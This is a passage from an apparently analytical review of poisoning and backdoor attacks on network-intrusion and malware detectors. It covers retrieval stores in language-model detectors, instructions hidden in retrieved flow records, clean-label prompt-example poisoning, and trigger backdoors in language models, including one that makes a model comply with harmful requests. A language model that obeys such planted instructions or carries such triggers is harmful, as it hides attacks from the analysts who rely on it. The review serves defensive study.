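The proposed defence replaces the final layer with a comparison between the query and the support examples. Before adapting the encoder, it also mixes the shared parameters with random ones, at 30% to 70%. The attack's success rate fell to about 20%, or chance, within a few epochs. Accuracy stayed above 96% on characters but dropped from about 50% to 35% on photographs. The random mixing was an important part of the defence, so an ordinary prototypical network wouldn't get the same protection just by having no trained final layer.

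Studies with larger fine-tuning sets also suggest that the amount of clean data matters. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) fine-tuned a language model containing nine triggers on between 1,000 and 512,000 examples. By 128,000 examples, some of the triggers had largely stopped working, whereas training for up to 25 epochs on the same data had no such effect. *Context is the Key* (2024) found the same trend in image models fine-tuned on 1%, 10% or all of the available data. In these studies, as in that of Chen and colleagues, adding new examples weakened the triggers more than repeating the same few, which had little effect.

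The type of backdoor can matter more than the amount of data, though. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) took models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. One backdoor disappeared after a single epoch, another faded slowly, and a third, which the attacker had built into the network's structure, remained. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in language-model agents survived fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean examples. Jin and colleagues' backdoor still worked 55% of the time after a victim fine-tuned the encoder on about 600,000 clean images of house numbers.

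*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution removes a backdoor if the loss function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. Neural networks don't generally have such a loss, and a company's 25 flows would come from a new attack and often a new network, rather than the original distribution.

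Adapting with a few examples probably removes less of an ordinary backdoor than full retraining does. For a backdoor like Jin and colleagues', which fine-tuning activates, using fewer examples could make the attack either weaker or stronger. They varied the amount of data the attacker had, but always gave the victim a large dataset. In a single run with a technique that updates only 2.5% of the model's parameters, the attack's success rate was 55%, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

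### Encoders for traffic and malware

Attackers would have suitable encoders to tamper with. *Convolutions are Competitive with Transformers for Encrypted Traffic Classification with Pre-training* (2025) describes pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled traffic as a common approach to classifying encrypted connections. But none of the backdoor studies above used an encoder for network traffic.

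In the nearest case, *Unveiling the Threat*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attacked encoders that identify wireless devices by tiny imperfections in their radio signals. The attacker retrains a clean encoder so that each of several triggers produces an embedding chosen in advance, then publishes it as an improved version. The attacker needs no data or labels from the victim. They report that the attack works on Wi-Fi and LoRa, a long-range radio protocol, and with several kinds of encoder.

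A prototype-based intrusion detector would assign the attacker's chosen embedding to the class with the nearest prototype. Without knowing the support set, the attacker couldn't be sure that this class would be benign traffic. Planting several triggers would improve the odds, but to find out which ones worked, the attacker would have to send traffic that might raise an alarm.

Encoders for program code can also pass on a backdoor when users fine-tune them on clean data. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models* reports this for three popular models, though for software-engineering tasks rather than malware detection. For malware, *PBP* (2024) considers a buyer who has to repair a backdoored classifier without having controlled its training.

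*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) argues that hidden triggers probably seldom reach detectors through public encoders, because antivirus companies usually train their detectors themselves and rarely start from public models. A small company with 25 labelled flows is more likely to download an encoder. It could instead pretrain one on its own unlabelled traffic, which is plentiful, but attackers may have sent some of it.

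## Poisoned example stores in language-model intrusion detection

Some detectors look up labelled flows in an example store and put them in a language model's prompt. A false record in that store can mislead the detector, even if it has no traffic encoder for an attacker to tamper with.

The records retrieved for each query serve as its support set, which may contain only a few examples. The detector in *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (2026), for example, selects twenty candidates and gives the model the closest three.

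For any one query, the poison share that matters is the share of the retrieved examples, not of the whole store. One bad record in a large store has no effect on most queries, but when a query retrieves it along with four others, it makes up 20% of the examples, whatever the size of the store. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a study of question answering, the attacker added five false texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 and got the desired answer 97% of the time. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that store, but they can outnumber the correct texts among those retrieved. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such poison can persist across queries and sessions.

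### The RAG-IDS experiment

Apurba and colleagues tested store poisoning on network flows with a detector they call RAG-IDS. Its store held 2,000 labelled records, 200 for each of ten classes (benign traffic and nine kinds of attack). Each record listed fewer than twenty of the 77 features the software computes, such as duration and packet counts. For each flow, RAG-IDS retrieved five records using both an embedding search and a keyword search. It then prompted Mistral-7B, a small open language model compressed to four bits per parameter, to name one of the ten classes. The test used 499 flows, about 50 per class, and three random seeds.

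Apurba and colleagues poisoned the store by adding copies of attack records relabelled as benign. Macro-F1 fell from 0.270 with a clean store to 0.242 at 5% poison and 0.167 at 30%. False records made up a much larger share of the benign class. At 5% poison, the store contained 100 false benign records and 200 genuine ones, so a third of the records labelled benign were false, and at 30% poison, three-quarters were.

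The damage was probably limited because many queries never retrieved a false record. Suppose the 100 copies were spread evenly among the 1,800 genuine attack records. An attack flow that retrieved five of these 1,900 records would get 0.26 false ones on average, and about three in four such flows would get none. At 30% poison, the average would be 1.25.

Macro-F1 also doesn't measure how often attacks pass as benign, which is this attacker's goal. If RAG-IDS mistakes a worm for a port scan, analysts still get an alarm. If poisoning then changes the answer to "benign", the alarm disappears, but macro-F1 may hardly change because both answers are wrong. Apurba and colleagues report no success rate for the relabelled records, so the number of alarms those records suppressed is unknown.

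### A weak detector before any attack

XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.678 on the same flows, compared with 0.270 for RAG-IDS with a clean store. The comparison doesn't show how the two would do with equal data, because XGBoost was trained on 3.2 million flows, about 1,600 times as many as the store contained. Apurba and colleagues suggest placing RAG-IDS behind a conventional detector rather than replacing it, partly because RAG-IDS can explain its verdicts. RAG-IDS is also slow, at about 1.9 seconds per flow, so a million flows would take one copy of the system 22 days. Even behind a faster detector, a poisoned store could lead analysts to dismiss a genuine alarm.

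Retrieval worked badly even without poison. In a separate test on 200 flows, the five retrieved records included at least one from the correct class for only 19% of the flows. Five records drawn at random from ten equally large classes would include one 41% of the time. The top record alone had the correct class for 17.5% of the flows, better than the 10% expected by chance, but the other four added only 1.5 percentage points. The five records therefore probably tended to come from the same class, usually the wrong one.

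Artificial records may be part of the reason. Apurba and colleagues enlarged each attack class in the training data to 50,000 flows by interpolating between real ones, then drew the store's records from the result. Only about 16% of the attack flows in that data were real. On average, fewer than one of the store's 200 records would be a real worm flow. Interpolation produces near-copies, which a search tends to return together and which spoiled the calibration of one of the filters the team tested. The text format may also have contributed, since Rehman and colleagues warn that language models can interpret numerical cues inconsistently.

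This makes the poisoning results hard to generalise. If the genuine records already lead the detector to the wrong class, adding a false one can do little to lower its accuracy. A detector with better retrieval would have more accuracy to lose, but its correct records might also outweigh the false ones.

### One or two false records

Apurba and colleagues also tried adding only one or two false records, using a single seed. Macro-F1 stayed at 0.2611. They attribute this to the clean records in the same prompt diluting the false ones.

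The test can't establish that false records don't mislead the model, because those records weren't aimed at any particular flow. The 499 test flows retrieved 2,495 records in total, so an average record in a store of 2,000 appeared in about 1.2 prompts, and one false record would have reached about one test flow. The score may have stayed the same because the false record didn't mislead the model or because it never appeared in a prompt.

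Other studies distinguish whether the system retrieves the poison from whether the poison then misleads the model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the system retrieves the poison and the model adopts its claim. *Architecture Matters* (2026) records retrieval and attack success separately. The success rate after retrieval can be much higher than the overall rate, as *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) found for a language model that writes program code. The model's store contained 85 poisoned items and 12,053 clean ones. The system retrieved a poisoned item for only eight of 50 requests that the attacker had not anticipated, and the attack succeeded in six of those. The success rate was therefore 12% overall and 75% after retrieval, though eight cases are too few to estimate the second rate precisely.

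An attacker who wants to hide a particular intrusion would add records resembling that intrusion. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the equivalent attack, CorruptRAG, on question answering. The attacker adds one false text for each of 100 chosen questions and has no access to the language model, the search system's parameters or the other texts. The system retrieves five texts per question. The attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across three datasets and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

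The attack may be weaker on flows. The attacker could put the exact question into the false text, which almost guaranteed that it would be retrieved, but someone planning an intrusion can only approximate the flow record it will produce. The attacker also used the false text to argue against the other texts, which an ordinary flow record doesn't allow because it has only numbers and a label. Most of the questions that Zhang and colleagues examined had fewer than three correct texts among the five retrieved, so there was little correct information to counter the false text.

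But Alparslan's single copied rows, described earlier, succeeded against tabular models more than half the time without any such persuasive text. Given these results, the RAG-IDS test isn't enough to conclude that one or two false records are harmless.

### The label-consistency check

The main defence in RAG-IDS looks for records whose labels don't match their embeddings. Apurba and colleagues average the embeddings of each class, as a prototypical network does, and compare every retrieved record with these averages. If the record is closest to the average of a different class from the one on its label, it gets a penalty:

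$$s = \frac{\delta_\ell - \delta_{\min}}{\delta_\ell + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\delta_\ell$ is the distance to the average of the labelled class, $\delta_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest class average, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a record labelled "benign" lies 1.0 from the benign average and 0.6 from the average of an attack class. The system multiplies the resulting penalty of 0.4 by 0.3 and subtracts the product from the record's retrieval score, so the record drops in the ranking and may be left out of the prompt. If the label matches the nearest average, the system only checks whether the record lies unusually far from that average.

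The full defence adds two further penalties, for records that aren't similar enough to the query and for text that resembles an instruction. Apurba and colleagues measure its success by "recovery", the defended detector's macro-F1 divided by the undefended detector's score on a clean store. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the undefended detector:

| Poison share | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1, defended | Recovery, defended | Same ratio, undefended |
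|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 | – | – |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The defended detector did no better than the undefended one at poison rates of 5% or more. At 30% poison, its reported recovery of 57% was below the 62% that the detector would have kept without the defense. The defense's advantage at 1% poison is smaller than the variation between seeds.

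Apurba and colleagues then tested each part of the defence separately, using one seed. The label-consistency check alone lowered macro-F1 from 0.222 to 0.210 at 10% poison and from 0.170 to 0.153 at 30%, although their abstract calls it the primary contributor to robustness. The other two parts hardly changed the scores. In the discussion, they acknowledge that the defence can lower the score and explain that moving records down the ranking can displace useful ones.

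The check uses the same embeddings as the search, and they separated the classes poorly. Many unpoisoned records probably lie closer to another class's average than to their own, and the check penalises these too. It could work better with an encoder that separates the classes well, because a relabelled attack record would then stand out from benign traffic.

Even then, an attacker could choose attack flows that already resemble benign traffic. The check also misses the botnet operator's unusual flows if their correct labels match the nearest average. Apurba and colleagues computed the class averages before adding any poison. If they had computed them at 30% poison, false records would have made up three-quarters of the benign class and pulled its average most of the way towards the attacks.

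A stricter filter removed records below a similarity threshold where possible, instead of moving them down the ranking. In a test with one seed and 1% poison, the detector's macro-F1 was 0.188 with this filter, worse than the 0.262 it scored with no defense.

### Hidden instructions and the number of records

In a second attack, Apurba and colleagues altered a retrieved record by adding an instruction to call the flow benign. They tried five versions, some phrased as commands and others as claims that someone had already checked the flow. The instruction flipped between 35% and 55% of the labels when the altered record was the only one in the prompt, but between 0.6% and 2.4% when the prompt also contained four clean records.

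Retrieving five records also made the detector more accurate. The ratios Apurba and colleagues report imply a clean macro-F1 of about 0.17 with one record, compared with 0.270 with five. Using one record instead of five would therefore reduce accuracy about as much as poisoning 30% of the store.

The low flip rates understate the harm. One of the commands flipped only 1.3% of labels in the five-record test but reduced macro-F1 from 0.270 to 0.230, so it probably caused other kinds of mistakes too. The defence reduced macro-F1 further for the three most explicit instructions, in one case from 0.240 to 0.161. It moves the suspicious record down the ranking without deleting the instruction, and this also reorders the clean records. With only one record there was nothing to reorder, so the defence had no effect.

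Clean records don't always give this much protection. Zhang and colleagues also put a direct instruction in one of five texts, and it succeeded between 64% and 95% of the time, though the models and task differed from those in RAG-IDS. In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), which combines hidden instructions with poisoned texts, the attack's failures were concentrated in models that follow instructions less well, such as smaller ones. A compressed Mistral-7B might be one of these, but it obeyed up to 55% of the instructions when it saw no other record, so the clean records must account for much of the difference.

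Retrieving more records doesn't necessarily help either. CorruptRAG succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 30 texts as when it retrieved five. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model additional correct information, the success rate of the older attack from *PoisonedRAG* fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. *ICLShield* (2025) also reports that extra clean examples can weaken a backdoor planted in a prompt's examples. More clean records therefore seem to help most when the false record is one example among several, and less when its text gives the model a reason to disregard the others.

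Retrieving more records helps only if the additional ones are clean. If the system retrieves five records for the prompt, an attacker who adds five false copies of one flow could fill all five places. If it retrieved ten, genuine records could fill the other five places, but the attacker could add more copies.

An attacker normally needs to be able to edit the text of numerical flow records to hide an instruction in a store of them. Logs are easier to get text into. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that attackers can choose the web addresses, email headers and attempted usernames that logs record. *LogJack* (2026) adds that applications often copy a user's input into the error messages they log. If a detector stores such text with its examples, an attacker could plant an instruction by sending traffic, without access to the store.

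### Poisoned examples with correct labels

The attacks on RAG-IDS used false labels or instructions. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, tested a clean-label attack on prompt examples in ordinary text classification. Their method, ICLPoison, changes up to five words, characters or word fragments in each example and leaves its label alone. It doesn't look for a particular wrong answer. It tries to disturb the model's internal representation of the example as much as possible:

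$$\max_{\delta}\; \min_{l}\; \left\lVert \frac{h_l(x)}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert} - \frac{h_l(\delta(x))}{\lVert h_l(\delta(x))\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the original example, $\delta(x)$ is the altered one, and $h_l$ is the vector representing the model's internal state in layer $l$ after it processes the prompt. The attacker looks for changes that make the smallest shift in this state across the layers as large as possible, because disturbing a single layer had less effect on accuracy.

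The prompts contained five examples. The table compares clean examples, examples with randomly chosen labels, and examples in which the attacker replaced up to five words with similar ones:

| Model and task | Clean | Random labels | Altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, film reviews (2 classes) | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama2-7B, news topics (4 classes) | 73.2% | 57.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4, film reviews (2 classes) | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
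| GPT-4, news topics (4 classes) | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.2% |

Llama2-7B scored far below the 50% or so that guessing would give on the film reviews. The altered examples must have made it reverse many answers or stop giving valid ones. In an intrusion detector, a reversed answer would hide an attack, while an invalid one would probably go to an analyst.

The smaller losses on GPT-4 don't prove that it is inherently more robust, because He and colleagues had to compute the changes on Llama2-7B instead of GPT-4. Random labels harmed GPT-4 less than altered words on both tasks, which suggests that it could already judge reviews and sort news without the examples. It may rely more on the labels of network flows if it is less able to classify them on its own.

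He and colleagues also tested altering only part of the pool from which they randomly drew examples. On Llama2-7B, altering 10% of the pool reduced accuracy on film reviews by more than 7%, and altering 20% reduced it by 15%. At 10%, only about 41% of prompts would contain an altered example, so accuracy on those prompts must have fallen by about 17% on average. An attacker has better odds when examples are retrieved by similarity than when they are drawn at random, because a poisoned record that closely resembles the target will usually reach the prompt.

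Using three or seven examples instead of five didn't stop the attack. But He and colleagues altered every example in that test, so it doesn't show whether adding clean examples would have helped.

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes ICLAttack, a backdoor version of this kind of attack. The attacker places a trigger in the examples or in the prompt's wording, and the model learns by analogy to respond to it, without any change to its parameters. The examples can keep their correct labels, but to make triggered attacks pass as benign, an intruder would then need genuine benign records containing the trigger, which are harder to supply than attack records.

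Neither method transfers directly to numerical flow records. A packet count has no synonym, and changing one of its characters changes the measurement.

### Tests with newer models

Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, but newer models are not automatically immune to store poisoning. Some recent studies have tested newer models, though mostly on question answering. *GuardRAG* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and *PIDP-Attack* reports that the attack from *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 83% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

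*Jev-IDS* tested two models from 2026 on network flows, but only with clean examples. One was Gemini 3.6 Flash. The other was Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Both had to separate attacks from benign traffic in 2,000 flows from an old public dataset, NSL-KDD. The table gives F1 for detecting attacks, which isn't comparable with the macro-F1 of RAG-IDS over ten classes:

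| Examples per class | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| 8 | 0.881 | 0.854 |

The examples barely improved Gemini's performance, while most of Jev's improvement came from the first example in each class. Gemini may have done well without examples because NSL-KDD has been public for years and could have been in its training data. It might depend more on the examples when the traffic is unfamiliar.

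If a model can classify flows nearly as well without examples, a defender could avoid the poisoned store by leaving them out, but would lose the means of teaching the detector a new attack. The defender could instead run the model both with and without the retrieved records and send any disagreement to an analyst. This would expose a false record that changes a correct verdict to "benign", but not one that confirms a mistake the model would have made anyway.

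## How much poison detectors trained on full datasets need

When a detector is trained on millions of records, the clean examples outweigh a few bad ones. This makes it hard for an attacker to degrade the detector's overall performance, but it protects much less against a backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in conventionally trained network and malware detectors by altering 1% or less of the training data.

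### Backdoors in flow classifiers

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues attacked classifiers that use summaries of connection logs. Each data point covers 30 seconds of connections between one internal machine and one port, and includes totals such as the bytes and packets sent each way and the number of connections per protocol.

In slides on the same work, Severi and colleagues describe an attacker who controls one or a few machines on the monitored network. The attacker can use these machines to open extra connections, but can't change or delete existing traffic and doesn't control the labels or the training. The attacker needs to know which features the classifier uses and have a small labelled sample of similar traffic.

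The trigger is a burst of real connections. The attacker estimates which eight features matter most to the classifier, then searches the botnet's own traffic for a run of connections that gives these features high values. The machine the attacker controls makes the same connections during its normal activity, and the defenders label the result benign. The classifier learns to treat the burst as a sign of benign traffic, so the botnet can later avoid detection by adding the burst to its own traffic. Severi and colleagues call this a clean-label attack, although connections an attacker plants on purpose are arguably not benign.

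The attack was tested on CTU-13, a public dataset that includes traffic from a botnet called Neris on a university network. With 0.1% of the training points poisoned, a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many decision trees, labeled up to 70% of the botnet points that carried the trigger as benign. With 1% poisoned, the success rate reached 95%. The attack was less effective against a neural network but still succeeded about 70% of the time with the full trigger. The poisoning reduced F1 on clean traffic by less than 0.037 on average, so an ordinary test would probably not reveal it.

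The best results are higher than an attacker could expect on average. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on defences, reports averages for the gradient boosting classifier over two ways of choosing the features. The attack succeeded 51% of the time at a poison share of 0.1%, 86% at 0.5% and 88% at 1%. At 5% the rate was slightly lower, at 80%, so the attacker gained most from the first 0.5%.

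Keeping the classifier private wouldn't have helped much, because attackers who ranked the features with a decision tree trained on their own sample did at least as well on average as those who queried the victim's classifier. In the few-shot backdoor tests on images, by contrast, keeping the encoder private stopped the attack almost completely.

Neither study states how many data points the classifier learned from, so the shares give only upper limits on the number of poison points. CTU-13's Neris recordings contain about nine million connections, and each data point summarises at least one, so a share of 0.1% is at most about 9,000 points and 0.5% at most about 45,000. The true numbers are probably much lower, because one point usually summarises many connections. A single machine that keeps contacting the same port produces 2,880 half-minute points a day, so it could produce 9,000 in just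 over three days, or sooner if it used several ports.

Severi and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell chat traffic from video traffic. In that experiment, 0.1% of the training set was a single point, so the full set must have held about a thousand points, and a 1% attack would have used about ten.

The success rate also depended on how the classifier represented traffic. When an autoencoder, a network that learns its own compressed features, replaced the fixed totals, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time at a poison share of 0.5%, 7% at 1%, and 63% at 10%. This matters for few-shot detectors because they also rely on learned features. However, the autoencoder test also used a different classifier from the one behind the best results and grouped the traffic into blocks of 100 connections, so the lower success rates may not be due to the learned features alone.

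### Altering one device's traffic

*PCAP-Backdoor* tests an attacker who supplies benign traffic from one device to a company that trains its detector on outside data. The attacker inserts short bursts of extra packets next to the device's normal ones. The detector uses running statistics of packet sizes and timing, so the bursts change the features of the surrounding traffic without any direct edits to those features. All the attack examples in the training data come from trusted sources and are unaltered.

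The main tests used traffic from nine internet-connected devices and an industrial control system. When 2% of the training data came from the poisoned recording, the poisoning's success rate was between 39% and 98%, depending on the type of attack the trigger had to hide. The rate was lowest for Mirai, a botnet, perhaps because each device contributed few packets to that dataset. The trigger also worked on malicious traffic from devices the attacker had not touched during training.

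The success rate was 84% against a detector that distinguishes three attacks on the internet-connected devices from benign traffic. Its data included 3.2 million packets for two of the attacks and fewer for Mirai. Since 80% of the data was used for training, a 2% poison share is at least 51,000 packets. A busy device could send that many in a short time. The count may include unaltered packets, because the program inserted bursts next to only a fifth of the packets in the poisoned recording.

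According to the study's abstract, 1% or less is enough, but the main comparison uses 2%. The packets were added to recorded traffic, not sent over a live network.

That comparison also shows how much more poison an attacker needs without a trigger. An attacker who only changed labels had to flip 15% to 80% of the training labels to make the detector classify every attack as benign. For one kind of flood, the attacker had to flip 35% of the labels, whereas the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time with 2% poisoned data. However, the backdoor hides only traffic that carries the trigger.

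### Backdoors in malware detectors

Poison counts are more exact for malware detectors because each data point is one file. Severi and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on features from 60,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and placed a trigger in some of the benign ones. The attack's success rate was 25% with 300 poisoned files (0.5%), 34% with 600 (1%), 59% with 1,200 (2%) and 99% with 2,400 (4%). With a stealthier trigger, it was 9% with 600 files and 49% with 2,400. These detectors needed a larger share of poisoned data than the flow classifiers for a similar success rate.

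*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increases the effect of each poisoned file. In its scenario, a company regularly updates a pretrained detector with newly collected programs. The attacker submits harmless programs to the collection and can see the scores the detector gives them before the update. Before adding the trigger, the attacker inserts bytes that make the detector rate a harmless program as probable malware. The program works as before, and its correct label is still "benign". The update trains the detector to classify the program as benign even though it looks malicious, and an easy way to fit that label is to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is benign.

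Xin and colleagues updated two detectors that read raw program files, using 32,000 programs, so a 1% poison share was 320 files. The table gives the mean success rate over five runs. The ranges cover two ways of inserting the extra bytes:

| Detector | Poisoned files | Trigger alone | With RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 320 (1%) | 5% | 65–73% |
| MalConv | 3,200 (10%) | 31% | 73–77% |
| MalConvGCG | 320 (1%) | 10% | 14% |
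| MalConvGCG | 3,200 (10%) | 27% | 38–46% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 98% throughout. The paper's text reports over 90% success on MalConv with 1% poisoned data, but the five-run means are clearly lower and individual runs varied widely. On MalConv, the inserted bytes greatly improved the attack at both poison shares. With these bytes, using ten times as many poisoned files raised the success rate only slightly, whereas with the trigger alone it rose from 5% to 31%. Xin and colleagues used the most malicious-looking files first, which may be why the later ones added less. MalConvGCG resisted the simple trigger, but combining RAMP with a trigger from earlier research gave over 99% success with 320 files. The number of poisoned files is therefore hard to interpret without a description of them.

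### Why clean examples don't cancel a trigger

Poison shares this small can hardly move a class average, because the poison counts only in proportion to its share of the class. For example, if a detector rescales its embeddings to length one, replacing 0.1% of a class's examples moves the class's average embedding, or prototype, by at most 0.002.

They don't hold a trigger's influence in place in the same way, because they contain no information about the trigger. A simplified detector illustrates this. Suppose it gives each item the score

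$$s = a + v\,t$$

where $a$ is the evidence of an attack from ordinary features, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the weight the detector gives the trigger, initially zero. The detector converts the score to a probability of attack, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. In training by gradient descent, an example with label $y$ (1 for attack, 0 for benign) changes the trigger's weight by

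$$\Delta v = -\frac{\eta}{B}\,(p - y)\,t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the number of examples processed together in a batch. A clean example has $t = 0$, so it leaves $v$ unchanged. A poisoned example labelled benign lowers $v$ by $\eta p/B$. After one pass through a dataset with $m$ poisoned examples, the weight is

$$v = -\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula. Once $v$ is low enough to outweigh $a$, the detector classifies an attack with the trigger as benign, while traffic without the trigger gets the same score as before.

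The formula also suggests why RAMP works. If the detector scores a poisoned program as harmless, with $p = 0.02$, the example hardly changes $v$. At $p = 0.85$, about the average score of RAMP's altered programs, it changes $v$ more than 40 times as much. The burst of connections in the flow attack may help for the same reason, since it gives benign traffic the feature values typical of a botnet.

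A real neural network uses many of the same parameters for the trigger and for ordinary features, so training on clean data can disturb the backdoor. If genuine attacks in the training data contain the trigger, they push $v$ back up. Decision trees don't learn by this formula, but they can put the examples with the trigger in a small group with its own score, however much other data there is.

### A near-constant number in language models

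If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, an attacker should need about as many for a huge dataset as for a moderate one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

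The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model trained on its standard amount of data. The attack worked on the larger model even though it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have compensated for the extra clean text. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, and 250 poisoned documents still worked. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

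However, they tested only a narrow set of easily measured behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German after a trigger. More complex behaviour might need more examples. They also didn't examine whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. In a test with the language switch, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a general minimum, and it can't be applied directly to flows, which contain far less information than a 1,680-token document.

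None of the traffic or malware studies above enlarged the training set while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so it is untested whether the number needed to mislead a detector stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The web-traffic experiment described earlier is at least consistent with a near-constant number, because poisoning 1% of the training set did harm only in the larger set, where 1% was many more requests.

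If the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a detector is also roughly constant regardless of dataset size, collecting more data would make a backdoor easier to plant. A company that gathers traffic from a thousand networks instead of ten gives attackers more places to insert the same few hundred examples. More clean data would still help against attacks that depend on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, such as shifting a class average.

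### Mislabelled security alerts

Security teams also use language models to decide which alerts need attention. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a team that downloads a fine-tuned model because it scores well on a benchmark. The team doesn't know that the publisher trained the model to ignore one user, whose username acts as the trigger.

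Researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, on 1,100 artificial alerts. The poison was 100 of these (9%), all malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were falsely labelled benign. In a separate test, both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts. After fine-tuning on clean data alone, Llama dismissed 20% of them and Qwen 71%.

The results don't clearly show that the models learned to ignore Alice in particular. Overall accuracy was 82.7% for both poisoned models, compared with 96% and 86% for the clean ones. In the clean dataset, 85% of the alerts were benign, so a model that dismissed every alert would have scored about 85%. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models dismissed malicious alerts from other users. The false labels may have made the models dismiss alerts in general, which a team would notice more easily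 than a backdoor.

The poisoned models still looked much better than the untuned ones, which were right only 17% to 18% of the time. But the untuned models dismissed none of Alice's alerts, and may have labelled almost everything malicious. A team that compared only accuracy would have replaced a model that raised too many alarms with one that missed attacks.

### Comparing the poison budgets

The table sets these attacks beside some of the few-shot results from earlier sections. The count for CTU-13 is an upper limit:

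| Case | Data | Attacker's goal | Attacker's access | Poison count | Poison share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, CTU-13 | Summaries of connections | Hide botnet traffic with a trigger | One or a few machines on the network | Up to 9,000 | 0.1% | 51% success |
| *PCAP-Backdoor*, four classes | Packets | Hide attacks with a trigger | Benign traffic of one device | At least 51,000 | 2% | 84% success |
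| Severi and colleagues, malware | Windows programs | Hide malware with a trigger | Contributed benign programs | 600 | 1% | 34% success |
| Xin and colleagues, MalConv | Windows programs | Hide malware with a trigger | Contributed benign programs, detector's scores | 320 | 1% | 65–73% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Text | Gibberish after a trigger | Contributed documents | 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens | Worked at every model size |
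| Karlsen and Eilertsen | Artificial alerts | Dismiss one user's alerts | Full control of fine-tuning | 100 | 9% | 100% dismissed |
| Liu and colleagues, few-shot | Photographs | Misclassify images with a trigger | Encoder and whole support set | 25 | 100% | 60–89% success |
| Xu and colleagues, few-shot MAML | Photographs | Reduce accuracy | Whole model, one support image | 1 | 4% | Accuracy down 15 points |
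| Apurba and colleagues, example store | Network flows | Reduce accuracy | Can add false records | 100 | 5% | Macro-F1 from 0.270 to 0.242 |

The fairest comparisons are within a single study, such as RAMP with and without its inserted bytes, where the training data and the number of poisoned files are the same. The next fairest comparison is between the two malware rows. Their attackers have the same goal and similar access, but one detector learned from precomputed features and the other was a pretrained network that read raw files.

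The two network-traffic backdoors also share a goal, but their poison counts use different units. One poisoned point in CTU-13 may summarise dozens of connections, while *PCAP-Backdoor* counts single packets. Severi and colleagues also calculated their success rate using only botnet points that a clean classifier would have caught, whereas *PCAP-Backdoor* used every sample with a trigger, including any that the detector would have missed anyway.

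The counts don't show that few-shot detectors are hundreds of times easier to backdoor. Liu and colleagues altered the entire support set and had the victim's encoder, while the attackers in the traffic studies had neither advantage and left at least 98% of the training data clean. Xu and colleagues needed just one image, but they caused a general loss of accuracy, which can't be compared with the success rate of a trigger. The only few-shot row with network flows involves false labels and a detector that was already weak.

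None of the studies in the table made a direct comparison, which would use the same attack, traffic and encoder and vary only the number of labelled flows, for example from 5 to 5,000 per class.

### Searching a large dataset for poison

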